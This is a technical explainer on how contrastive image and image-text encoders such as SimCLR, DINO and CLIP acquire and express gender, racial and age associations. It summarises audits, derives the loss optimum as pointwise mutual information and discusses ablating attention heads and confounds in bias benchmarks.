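Yfantidou found fairness gains with self-supervised learning on hospital measurements, sleep recordings, and behaviour tracked through phones and other devices, not on images. The study still concerns contrastive learning, because its self-supervised model was a version of SimCLR adapted to such data.

It measured how far the ratio of two groups' error rates, or of their rates of positive predictions, departed from 1. For predicting deaths in hospital, the average departure was 0.24 with supervised training and 0.21 with the best self-supervised model. For detecting depression, the figures were 0.23 and 0.17, and for telling sleep from waking they were nearly the same.

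The largest improvement was in the depression models, but it is the least useful because both models were barely better than chance. They scored 0.534 and 0.524 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For people with disabilities, the score was 0.613 with supervised training and 0.323 with self-supervision, although that group was small and the estimates are very uncertain. Fairness also depended on how many layers the researchers retrained after pretraining, so it is difficult to credit the pretraining alone.

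### Are contrastive encoders worse than the alternatives?

Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, repeated the association tests on vision transformers, the design behind most current encoders. The table lists their effect size for men, women, careers and families. It also gives the average effect size, ignoring sign, over the 14 tests about people, calculated here from their published results.

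| Encoder | What it learns to do | Career / family | Average over 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | Match views, with negatives | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| DINO | Match views, without negatives | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| MSN | Match a masked view to a full one, without negatives | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| BEiT | Predict hidden patches | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| MAE | Reconstruct hidden patches | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| iGPT | Predict the next pixel | 0.22 | 0.79 |

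MoCo, the only one of the six models trained with negatives, had by far the strongest association between men and careers, yet the lowest average association across the tests. Contrastive learning therefore looks like the worst choice if only gender and careers are tested, but the best if the tests are averaged. Brinkmann and colleagues count significant associations and conclude that methods that match views are less biased than those that predict pixels or patches. This is compatible with Sirotkin and colleagues' findings, because they compared contrastive encoders with encoders trained on puzzles or clustering, not on masked prediction.

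The most likely explanation for the career result is the training method, including its augmentations, rather than the data. The MoCo encoder in the table was trained on a smaller version of ImageNet than the others, but when the researchers trained both MoCo and MAE from scratch on that version, using the same basic network, the effect was 1.25 for MoCo and 0.50 for MAE. However, each result comes from a single encoder, and the researchers took each encoder's embeddings from the layer that works best for classification, which isn't always the same layer.

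They then added about 159,000 edited images in which software had replaced men with women or the reverse. MoCo's effect fell from 1.25 to 1.04, and MAE's rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55. The data therefore matters too, but the same change to it can have different effects under different losses.

Encoders trained on the same images can have opposite associations. In the test that compares European and Native Americans with pleasant and unpleasant pictures, the effect was 0.84 for DINO and −1.15 for MAE. If encoders only copied how often people and objects appear together, the signs should match. However, the test used only eight photographs per group, so brightness or background could easily change the sign. All six encoders placed women closer to families and Arab-Muslims closer to unpleasant pictures, so the training images probably contribute to those two associations.

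Network design complicates the comparison further. The number of associations fell towards the later layers in vision transformers that match views, but rose in Sirotkin and colleagues' contrastive ResNets. In the same 15 tests, the average effect also differed by model size, falling from 0.78 in the smallest iGPT to 0.53 in the largest, and from 0.74 to 0.63 in MAE.

An encoder trained without negatives can still use people as a cue. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that both SimCLR and Barlow Twins, a method without negatives, judged certain pictures of fish to be similar partly because of the body of the person holding the fish. SimSiam, which also uses no negatives, moved a rare class towards a similar common one.

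### What has changed with DINOv2 and DINOv3

As image-only pretraining has moved away from negative examples, many engineers have replaced SimCLR and MoCo with the DINO family. The newer DINO models train on much larger image collections, and what they encode can't be inferred from the effect sizes measured on ImageNet encoders.

*DINOv2* (2023) checks the labels that its largest model gives to faces, using a test similar to the SEER test, and reports no clear pattern against any gender, skin tone or age group. But on photographs of household objects from 54 countries, the model's performance was 25.7% lower for Africa than for Europe, and 31.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones.

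The fairness analysis in *DINOv3* (2025) covers only geography and income. Performance was 23% lower for the poorest households than for the richest, and the relative difference between Europe and Africa was over 14%, compared with over 17% for DINOv2 in the same analysis. The DINOv2 paper reports a different figure for its own model, so numbers from the two papers aren't directly comparable. An encoder could get better at recognising a stove in a poor household without changing how it encodes race.

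Gaps in accuracy between regions also seem to depend little on the training loss. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found that accuracy varied by region in a similar way whatever the network design or training procedure. The gaps were largest for objects whose appearance varies most between rich and poor homes.

A more recent audit, *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), tested image encoders that users can steer with text prompts, which change the parts of a picture the encoder highlights. The researchers measured how much more strongly prompts about crime highlighted Black people than prompts about occupations did. For a system built on DINOv2, this difference grew from 0.017 at a low steering strength to 0.092 at full strength. That system was the most biased of the seven steerable encoders tested, but all of them showed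 the effect.

With steering off, every prompt produced the same highlights, so the difference was exactly zero. The audit also found that steering doesn't remove demographic information from the embeddings. An image-only encoder can therefore carry information about race that has no connection to a word like "criminal" until someone trains the encoder to respond to text.

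## How captions tie groups to concepts in image-text pretraining

CLIP learns from the captions in its training data how words relate to pictures of people. A caption can link a word to a gender without mentioning gender, because training matches the caption with everything the image encoder extracts from the picture.

### A caption that never mentions gender

Suppose the photograph of the woman in scrubs has the caption "Nurse on the night shift". The loss doesn't specify which part of the picture those words describe. Training moves the caption's embedding towards the image's embedding, which may represent the scrubs, the corridor, the woman's hair and her perceived gender. It also moves the caption's embedding away from those of the other images in the batch.

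Let t be the caption's embedding, v the embedding of its own image, and $P_j$ the softmax probability that the model gives to image j as the match. For the half of CLIP's loss that picks an image for each caption, and ignoring the rescaling of embeddings to length 1, a training step moves t in the direction

$$
\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(v - \sum_j P_j v_j\Big)
$$

The sum covers every image in the batch, including the caption's own. The caption's embedding therefore moves towards whatever its image has more of than the weighted average image. If every photograph in the batch shows a corridor, the corridor has no effect on where the embedding moves.

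A single photograph teaches the model little about nurses and gender, since the next may show a man, but the effect builds up over many captions. Suppose every image shows either one woman or one man, and one coordinate of the embedding is +1 for women and −1 for men. If women are 85% of the images captioned "nurse" but 45.5% of all images, the nurse images average 0.70 on this coordinate and the whole collection averages −0.09. Early in training, when the softmax gives all images similar weights, the embeddings of "nurse" captions move towards women in proportion to the difference, 0.79. The average push along this coordinate disappears only when images of women receive 85% of the softmax weight for a "nurse" caption.

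Those weights soon become uneven because, as *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out, a low temperature in CLIP also concentrates the push on the hardest negatives. For a caption about a nurse, these are mainly other hospital photographs, many of which may show male doctors.

### The score that minimises the loss

The 85% stopping point is a case of a more general result. Imagine a caption y and a set of images, one of which is its true partner while the others come at random from the data. If image i is the partner, the probability of drawing this set is $p(x_i \mid y)$ multiplied by the ordinary probability $p(x_l)$ of every other image. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* compares these products for each possible partner. Dividing them all by the product of every image's ordinary probability gives

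$$
P(i \text{ is the partner}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid y)/p(x_i)}{\sum_j p(x_j \mid y)/p(x_j)}
$$

The loss is lowest when the model's softmax reproduces these probabilities. The exponential of the model's score is then proportional to $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$, regardless of the number of negatives.

This leaves some freedom, because adding the same amount to all of one caption's scores doesn't change which image wins. The other half of CLIP's loss, which picks a caption for each image, allows a separate addition for each image instead. Only a single constant added to every score satisfies both halves. With the score written as cosine similarity divided by temperature, the optimum is

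$$
\frac{\mathrm{sim}(x, y)}{\tau} = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + \text{constant}
$$

*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki et al., 2024) gives this result for CLIP's two-part loss. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the text. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, zero if they are independent, and negative if they occur together less often.

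*A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2025) describes the same idea as a "tilting". It starts from a dataset in which the captions have been shuffled among the images. The model's similarity scores then give some image-caption pairs more weight and others less, so that the reweighted data resemble the real data as closely as possible. If women appear with "nurse" more often in the real data than in the shuffled data, those pairs gain weight.

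Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons why a real encoder may not reach the optimum. Training can settle on an inferior solution, and the similarity between two embeddings may be too simple a function to match every PMI value. The formula therefore predicts the direction in which training pushes a score better than it predicts the exact score.

### Working out the gap for "nurse"

The example needs only group shares, because p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)) is the same as p(x | y)/p(x). Women are 0.85/0.455 = 1.87 times as common among images captioned "nurse" as among all images. The figure for men is 0.15/0.545 = 0.28. If images within each gender are otherwise interchangeable, the ideal difference between their scores is

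$$
\ln\frac{0.85}{0.455} - \ln\frac{0.15}{0.545} \approx 1.9
$$

Multiplying this by the temperature gives a difference in cosine similarity. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024), CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07, can't fall below 0.01, and ended at exactly 0.01 in every CLIP model the guide considered. At that temperature, the ideal gap in cosine similarity is only about 0.02.

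The same calculation works for other invented words, again with women making up 45.5% of all images. A positive gap favours women.

| Share of women among images captioned with the word | Ideal score gap | Gap in cosine similarity at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.78 | 0.048 |
| 85% | 1.92 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 45.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | −1.55 | −0.016 |

The gap is zero at 45.5%, not at 50%, because the model learns co-occurrence relative to base rates. If women made up 85% of all the images, a word that appeared with women 85% of the time would have no association with gender at the optimum.

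Real images contain much more than gender. Suppose a man and a woman in scrubs appear in otherwise matching photographs and are equally likely to be captioned "nurse". An ideal model would give both pictures the same score for "nurse", even if the average gap between all images of women and men were 1.9, because the scrubs would account for the difference. If websites more often called the man a doctor, some of the gap would remain. An encoder with limited capacity might also use gender as a rough substitute for details it hasn't learned, and so score the two pictures differently when an ideal model wouldn't.

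### How 0.02 can change a ranking

When CLIP chooses between labels, it divides the similarities by the temperature before applying the softmax. A difference of 0.019 becomes 1.9 again, which multiplies the odds by about 6.8. If the man's picture is equally likely to be labeled "nurse" or "doctor", and the woman's differs only in having a "nurse" similarity 0.019 higher, hers has an 87% chance of being labeled "nurse".

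Small differences in similarity affect which results come first in image search, even though it has no softmax. Suppose a collection has equally many photographs of male and female nurses. Within each gender, the photographs' similarities to the word "nurse" follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the women's average is 0.02 higher. Women then make up 69% of the top half of the results and about 95% of the top 1%, so people who look only at the first page would see hardly any men.

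*Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) tested image search with CLIP by removing or replacing the gendered words in captions and using the edited captions as queries. On a set of 1,000 images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, about 64% of the retrieved images showed men. The number of men in the collection could explain some of this, so the figure can't be attributed entirely to associations that CLIP learned from captions.

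### Does CLIP follow co-occurrence in practice?

Experiments with objects suggest that it often does. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. They calculated the PMI of pairs of words in the captions, then generated 200,000 images, each combining a second concept with an object that CLIP had to name. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, presumably across groups of images, since the answer for any one image is either right or wrong.

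Generated pictures of unusual combinations might be harder to recognise for other reasons, although Qu and Xie found that the pictures looked realistic. They also pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, where the correlation was weaker, at 0.75, and the accuracy gap was 10 points. This is better evidence that an object's score depends on what appears with it, because the original object stays in the photograph. But they did not change the training data, so the experiment doesn't directly test where the effect comes from.

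Using a larger model barely narrowed the gap on the generated images, which was 14.8 points for the smallest model and 13.4 for the largest. Fine-tuning CLIP on images with pasted objects cut the gap to 1 point on new images of that kind but barely changed it on the generated ones. The effect also appeared in LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to questions whose concepts often occur together, regardless of the correct answer.

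Co-occurrence only partly determines what CLIP learns. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) concludes that CLIP also learns classes of objects independently of one another. A CLIP model could therefore recognise a male nurse from his uniform and the ward around him, even if his gender lowered the image's match score for "nurse".

Qu and Xie counted words that appear together in the same caption. That method would miss a caption that says "nurse" under a photograph of a woman but doesn't mention her gender. Finding such cases requires labels for the people in the pictures, and LAION-400M came without them.

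### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) added these labels automatically. Some of the original web addresses no longer worked, so they used a copy with about 376 million image-caption pairs. They used the YOLO11 object detector to draw 277 million boxes around people, then discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels didn't reliably match human ones below that size. About 200 million boxes remained, in 108 million images.

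To label perceived gender, the researchers first used three AI models that can describe images to classify 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, with a looser rule for the rare "mixed" category, and used most of them to train a SigLIP encoder as a classifier. They then used that classifier to label all 200 million boxes.

For perceived race or ethnicity, the researchers began with captions containing country names and related terms. They kept a box as a training example only if all three models assigned it the category that the caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the boxes examined for the Black category but only 2.7% for the Latino category, then trained a second SigLIP classifier on these examples. The selection favours people whose appearance fits a common idea of their category, and the researchers state that the labels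 describe perception, not identity.

They checked each stage:

| Stage | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | One person reviewed 200 images | 82.5% correct; 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person; 7.5% missed someone |
| Gender | Images held back from training | 97.2% accuracy |
| Gender | Two other datasets with human labels, Phase and FACET | 95% and 90% accuracy |
| Race or ethnicity | Images held back from training | About 87% accuracy |
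| Race or ethnicity | Two people labelled 648 images | Agreement of 0.638 with the classifier and 0.654 with each other |

The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa values, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The classifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but this level of agreement also shows how uncertain labels of perceived race are. Accuracy on held-back images was high partly because clear examples were selected.

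In the same human check, the gender classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender when the annotators considered it unclear. In some cases it seems to have relied on clothing because most of the person was hidden. Using such cues is reasonable for measuring what a model could learn from a picture, but it means the "gender" labels partly record correlates of gender.

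### Who appears, and with which words

The classifier labelled 42% of the boxes male and 35% female, and the rest mixed or unclear. Boxes labelled female therefore make up 45.5% of those labelled male or female, the base rate used in the "nurse" example. Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women. The others show people of only one perceived gender or nobody whose gender is clear, which gives the model many chances to connect a caption's words with a gender.

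White people make up about 28% of the boxes in LAION-400M, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifier labeled more than half of the boxes "unclear". On the test images, it gave White people that label more often than others, so their true share is probably higher. The researchers found a similar composition in CC12M, a web collection of 12 million images, which suggests that LAION-400M is not unusual.

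They then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "fraud", "arrest" and "suspect", and compared each group's share of the matching images with its usual share.

| Group | Change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

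A 206% increase means that people perceived as Middle Eastern appear with these words about three times as often as their overall share would predict. The optimal score contains the logarithm of this ratio. If the ratios of 3.06 for Middle Eastern people and 0.78 for White people held for a single word, the optimal scores for the two groups would differ by ln(3.06/0.78), or about 1.4, which is 0.014 in cosine similarity.

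A caption can match the list without accusing the person in the photograph. "Arrest" could accompany a picture of a police officer, and "prosecution" one of a lawyer. The list also includes "battery", which also has an innocent meaning. The contrastive loss doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it pulls the whole caption towards the whole image. A photograph of a victim could therefore strengthen the link between the victim's group and words about crime.

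Captions also differ in tone, but whether they look worse for men or for women depends on the measure. Among captions that a word-based scoring program did not rate exactly neutral, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The highest share was 40%, for Middle Eastern people. However, a separate classifier detected more hate speech in captions for images of women. That classifier focuses on hatred of women and immigrants, and many of its high scores came from sexual content.

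### Predicting CLIP's associations from its data

Girrbach and colleagues next tested whether these patterns predict what CLIP learns about gender. Their main analysis used 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that each appear at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the images that have the word in their caption and show only women or only men, then calculated the share that show women.

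For CLIP, the researchers calculated an effect size like the one in Steed and Caliskan's association test, but between a single word and photographs of women and men. They did this separately for images from LAION-400M, images from Phase, and a set of faces called CausalFaces. They then fitted a straight line predicting the association in CLIP from the association in the data.

The linear fit had an R² of 0.71 for the LAION-400M photographs, and 0.57 and 0.64 for the other two sets. An R² of 0.71 means that how often a word appears with women and men accounts for 71% of the variation between words in how strongly CLIP associates them with one gender over the other. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models. It was weaker for a second list of words, probably because that list has more general adjectives that often appear in captions without people.

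The paper summarises this as predicting 60–70% of CLIP's gender bias, which is easy to misread. R² measures how closely the points fit a straight line, not the size of the bias or the proportion of harm that comes from the data. It would be 1 if CLIP made every association exactly twice as strong as the captions implied, and also if every association were tiny but in proportion to the data.

The result is also correlational, because the researchers did not train CLIP on data with different gender shares. For example, women in the photographs might smile more often, and CLIP might link a word to smiling. The data would then predict an apparent association between the word and women, but changing the number of women might not remove it. SigLIP, which supplied the gender labels, also learned from images and captions. If both models rely on the same clothing to recognise gender, the fit could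 look better than it would if people had reported their own gender.

The researchers repeated the analysis with two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They produced 100 images for each word and counted how many showed women, and the fits had R² values of 0.64 and 0.63. Stable Diffusion is trained to remove noise from images rather than match them with captions, so similar associations can pass from data to a model without a contrastive loss on the images. It isn't fully independent evidence, however, because it encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder.

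The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not perceived as White. The figures for crime words show how often racial groups appear with those captions, but they don't establish how much of that pattern CLIP learned.

Even for gender, the fit was poor within narrower sets of words. Of 59 crime words, all but "felony" leaned towards men in both the data and CLIP. But among these words, a stronger lean in the data only weakly predicted a stronger lean in CLIP. The researchers attributed this to the small number of words. It could also be partly because nearly all the words lean the same way, which makes it harder to fit a line.

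### What the straight line misses

The optimum of the loss suggests that a straight line is the wrong shape. If q is the share of women among images captioned with a word and b is their share among all images, the ideal score gap is

$$
\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}
$$

The gap changes faster as q approaches 0% or 100%. Raising q from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the gap, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 1.21. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar pattern at one end of their data, where words that appear almost entirely with men had even stronger associations in CLIP than a straight line would predict. Still, fitting a curve instead raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

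Words that appear about equally often with women and men tend to lean towards men in CLIP, whereas the formula predicts a slight lean towards women at the optimum because the data contains more men. CLIP may treat men as the default when a caption just refers to a person, or the test photographs may differ in some way besides gender.

Measurement error probably accounts for some of the 29% to 43% of the variation that remains unexplained, so not all of it is bias that the model added. For a word with 100 usable images, half of them of women, chance alone gives the estimated share of women a standard error of five percentage points. Wrong gender labels add further error.

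Indirect co-occurrence may also tie a word to a group. The word may seldom appear with people but often appear with another word that does. For example, most pictures captioned "thermometer" might show only the object, but if other captions mention thermometers and nurses together, the text encoder may place the two words close to each other. "Thermometer" could then pick up some of the association between nurses and women.

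As an invented example of such an effect, suppose the text embeddings for "thermometer" and "nurse" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the part of "thermometer" not shared with "nurse" is unrelated to gender. If "nurse" is 0.019 more similar to images of women than to images of men, "thermometer" will be 0.6 × 0.019 ≈ 0.011 more similar to them. Counting the women in pictures captioned "thermometer" would not reveal that this difference comes from the word's similarity to "nurse".

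Girrbach and colleagues consider indirect co-occurrence a more promising explanation than further curve-fitting, but they did not measure it. They suggest label propagation, which would repeatedly spread each word's association with gender to the words it often appears with. If the resulting values predicted CLIP's associations better than direct counts did, that would support the explanation. Testing whether the optimiser or the data sampling method also matters would require training new CLIP models from scratch.

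## Which features are entangled with gender, race and age in CLIP models

A CLIP model learns from captions to associate words with groups of people, and audits measure how strong those associations are. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues carried out one of the first audits in 2021, using a short list of captions about race and crime. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Agarwal's team found CLIP matched White people with the label "white" less readily than it matched other people with the labels for their own groups. Later audits cover hundreds of words and compare several versions of CLIP. Some associations appear in every version, while others reverse between versions.

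### Occupations

Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, tested 33 healthcare jobs on four models, two from OpenAI and two from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP trained on the LAION-2B collection. For each job, they wrote a prompt such as "Photo of a dentist", ranked the faces in FairFace by their similarity to it, and counted who appeared in the top 100. FairFace has no job labels and roughly equal numbers of men and women, so a model that doesn't link the job to gender should return about 50 men.

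| Job | Men in the top 100, average | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4% | 1–10% |
| Hospital receptionist | 10% | 0–28% |
| Gynaecologist or obstetrician | 42% | 24–67% |
| Dermatologist | 49% | 13–81% |
| Paramedic | 76% | 73–79% |
| Hospital guard | 83% | 77–92% |
| Ambulance driver | 91% | 88–95% |

For dermatologists, two of the models returned 78 and 81 men and the other two returned 24 and 13, differences hidden by a balanced average. The results of auditing one CLIP model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. Results for race varied even more. Indian faces were the largest group for 28 of the 33 jobs in the smaller OpenCLIP model but for nine in the larger one, although both were trained on the same dataset. When one group leads for nearly every job, the model may be associating it with medicine in general or with the wording of the prompt.

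The top 100 is less than 0.1% of FairFace's 108,501 photographs, so even a small difference in similarity can fill it with photographs of one group. These percentages are a good guide to what someone searching for pictures would see, but they don't reliably indicate distances in the embedding space.

Siddiqui and colleagues found their largest bias scores for age, because people aged 20 to 49 dominated nearly every list. However, they compared the results with an even split between that group, people under 20 and people over 49, even though few surgeons are under 20 and FairFace is balanced by race and gender but not by age. Differences between jobs are more informative. People over 49 made up 35% of the results for speech therapists and 8% for paramedics. Paediatricians had the most faces under 20, at 18%, perhaps because the models associate the word with the patients.

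Looking at gender and race separately can also hide associations with a combination of the two. When Hamidieh and colleagues searched FairFace for "a photo of a homemaker" with an OpenCLIP model, more than half of the top 100 results were Indian women, who make up about 7% of the dataset.

### Women doctors mistaken for nurses

FairFace doesn't record which faces belong to doctors, so these searches have no right answers. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) instead uses FACET, a set of photographs of people with labels for occupation, perceived gender and age. An OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B identified the right occupation in 64.3% of 25,416 FACET photographs, which covered 42 occupations.

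To compare the model's answers for men and women, they used Cramér's V:

$$
V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G, K) - 1)}}
$$

N is the number of photographs, G the number of groups and K the number of different answers. The χ² statistic grows as the groups' answers diverge. With two groups, V is 0 if both get the same mix of answers and 1 if they have no answers in common. For example, if a model had only two possible answers and gave one to 78% of women and 39% of men, V would be about 0.39.

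After correcting for the number of tests, Yasser and colleagues found significant gender disparities in 19 of the 42 occupations and significant age disparities in seven. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. It correctly labelled only 13.4% of the female doctors and 37.2% of the male ones. It made the opposite error more often with men, labelling 20.1% of male nurses as doctors, compared with 3.1% of female nurses. It also labelled 38.6% of female craft workers as sellers, compared with 14.2% of male ones.

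The largest age disparity was among guards. The model recognised 89.3% of the young guards and 44.8% of the older ones, although the test included only 29 older guards.

### Four attention heads

Yasser and colleagues then searched for the parts of the encoder responsible. The encoder cuts a picture into patches and processes them in 24 layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which are small units that each combine information from the patches in their own way. That makes 384 heads. Their outputs add up, so the image embedding is

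$$
z = z_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{24}\sum_{h=1}^{16} c_{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{24} m_l
$$

where $z_0$ comes from the patches at the start, $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head h in layer l, and $m_l$ is the contribution of the rest of that layer. Every term lies in the same space as the text embeddings, which makes it possible to compare a single head's contribution with a phrase.

For each occupation, the researchers averaged each head's contribution over all the photographs. They compared this average with the text embeddings for the occupation and for descriptions such as "female person" and "older person". They flagged a head as suspect if, for at least one occupation, its link to one demographic description was stronger than its link to any other by a set margin and its link to the occupation met a minimum.

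To set the cut-offs, they tried 2,400 combinations. For each one, they disabled all the suspect heads by replacing each head's output with its average over all the photographs, so the output no longer depended on the individual photograph.

The selected combination reduced gender disparity the most without lowering accuracy. It consisted of four heads, two in the third-to-last layer and one in each of the last two layers.

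As a check, they used TextSpan, a method that finds the phrases that best explain how an attention head's output varies between photographs. They added the 42 occupations and six demographic descriptions to its list of 3,497 general phrases. The phrases selected for the suspect head in the final layer included "A photo of a woman".

Disabling the four heads lowered the overall V by about 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362, and raised accuracy slightly, to 64.7%. The researchers also disabled four random heads from the same layers in each of ten trials. In those trials, V averaged 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But they had chosen the cut-offs using the same photographs and measure, a risk they acknowledge, while the random heads were not selected using either, so the effect might be smaller on new photographs.

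The effect on doctors was much larger:

| Heads disabled | Women labelled doctor / nurse | Men labelled doctor / nurse | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% / 78.2% | 37.2% / 39.4% | 0.399 |
| The one in the final layer | 26.3% / 60.9% | 38.3% / 37.8% | 0.237 |
| All four | 29.6% / 55.3% | 38.3% / 36.7% | 0.212 |

The final-layer head alone accounts for 87% of the reduction in V. With all four heads disabled, the gap between the shares of women and men mistaken for nurses fell from 38.8 to 18.6 percentage points.

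However, accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, the largest drop for any of the 19 occupations. Some of the model's earlier accuracy on nurses had come from its tendency to label women as nurses. Yasser and colleagues conclude that disabling heads can move bias from one occupation to another, and they recommend it only for diagnosis. Because the drop is measured across all nurses, it is clearer evidence that errors moved than that bias did.

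For age, the same procedure picked three heads, but disabling them lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222. The model still recognised 44.8% of the older guards, and V for guards rose from 0.238 to 0.247. One of the three was the final-layer head already picked for gender, so that head doesn't respond to gender alone. Age may be spread over many heads, or the method may be poor at finding the relevant ones. There was also less age disparity to remove.

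### Crime and character words

Hamidieh and colleagues compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words that could be harmful if a model tied them to a group, and tested it on four CLIP models with FairFace. For each word and group, they calculated an effect size like Steed and Caliskan's, which compares how similar the group's images and everyone else's are, on average, to a caption containing the word. For each of five racial groups, the table gives the crime-related word with the highest effect size in the OpenCLIP model.

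| Group | Word | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | terrorist | 1.05 |
| East Asian | abnormal | 0.40 |
| Black | felon | 0.37 |
| White | psychopath | 0.32 |
| Latino | gang-related | 0.20 |

Every group has a highest-scoring word, even if the association is weak, so the effect size matters more than the word. If the similarities follow bell curves, an effect size of 1.05 means that a random Middle Eastern face matches "terrorist" better than a random face from the other groups roughly 78% of the time. For Latino faces and "gang-related", the figure is about 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Favorable associations can also be strong, such as the one between White people and "attorney", which had an effect size of 0.87.

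Among words for behaviour, "ambitious" had the highest score for men (0.53) and "bossy" the highest for women (0.60). The highest-scoring occupation for women was "princess" (1.09), but that word refers to women by definition, so its high score isn't evidence of bias.

Of the four models, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to reduce gender bias had the least gender bias and the most racial bias. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that correcting one attribute can make another worse. Their comparison isn't exact, because the corrected model divides pictures into smaller patches than the OpenAI model they compared it with.

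They also argue that FairFace shows only faces, so any association must come from the model. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) consider FairFace's pictures too visually noisy to support that conclusion. They used written names and pictures from the Chicago Face Database, whose participants stated their own race and gender. They tested how two CLIP models and BLIP-2, another image-text model, associated these groups with pleasant and unpleasant words and images. The most negative scores on a standardised scale were −1.43 for Black women and −1.31 for Black men. White men and women scored about 0.45, and Asian women scored 1.21. The negative associations with Black people therefore don't depend on FairFace's backgrounds.

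### Objects, clothing and backgrounds

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that CLIP associates ties, cars and tools with men. Such objects also appear in the photographs researchers use to measure gender bias, which makes the bias scores harder to interpret. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined FACET and three other datasets with equal numbers of women and men. They trained classifiers to predict a person's gender without a clear view of the person, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

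| What the classifier received | Accuracy on FACET | Range over four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the objects in the picture | 70.6% | 70.6–81.3% |
| The picture with the person blacked out | 62.1% | 58.3–66.3% |
| Colours, at 8 × 8 pixels | 57.0% | 56.3–68.0% |
| Lighting only | 49.9% | 49.9–60.1% |

They then altered the objects or backgrounds and measured CLIP's bias again. Their measure, MaxSkew, is the logarithm of the ratio of the more common gender's share of the top 1,000 search results to one half. Blacking out 10% of the objects in FACET changed the score of one CLIP model by 22%. Slightly blurring the backgrounds of another dataset, PHASE, changed it by 43%. Changes to lighting usually had little effect.

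If 75% of the results show women, the score is 0.405. A 22% change in that score would mean that about 69% or 82% of the results show women. Hirota and colleagues report only the size of each change, not its direction, so we can't tell from their figures whether ordinary tests overstate or understate CLIP's bias. Hiding objects can also remove relevant evidence, such as a stethoscope that helps identify a doctor of any gender.

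The bias measured in a CLIP model depends on the choice of photographs, even within one dataset. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (*From Global to Local*, 2025) sorted the PHASE pictures into clusters and measured the bias of 29 CLIP models in each. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Across the models, gender bias on the guitar pictures was almost uncorrelated with overall gender bias (−0.12).

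Given these results, some of the gap between men and women in the FACET experiment on doctors and nurses could come from where people stood or what they held. Disabling a head linked to "a photo of a woman" narrowed the gap, which is evidence that cues to gender matter, but the head could be responding to a skirt or a hairstyle as well as to a face. Clothing is especially hard to separate from gender because it stays sharp when the background is blurred and is one of the cues annotators use to judge gender.

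Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a test set without such correlations. Image generators could produce matched pictures of men and women, but they have their own biases. They therefore recommend publishing each bias score together with how much it changes when objects and backgrounds change.

### The language of the prompt

Engineers can make CLIP multilingual by replacing its text encoder and leaving its image encoder fixed. Only the text embeddings change, but this alone can strengthen the link between a word and a demographic group.

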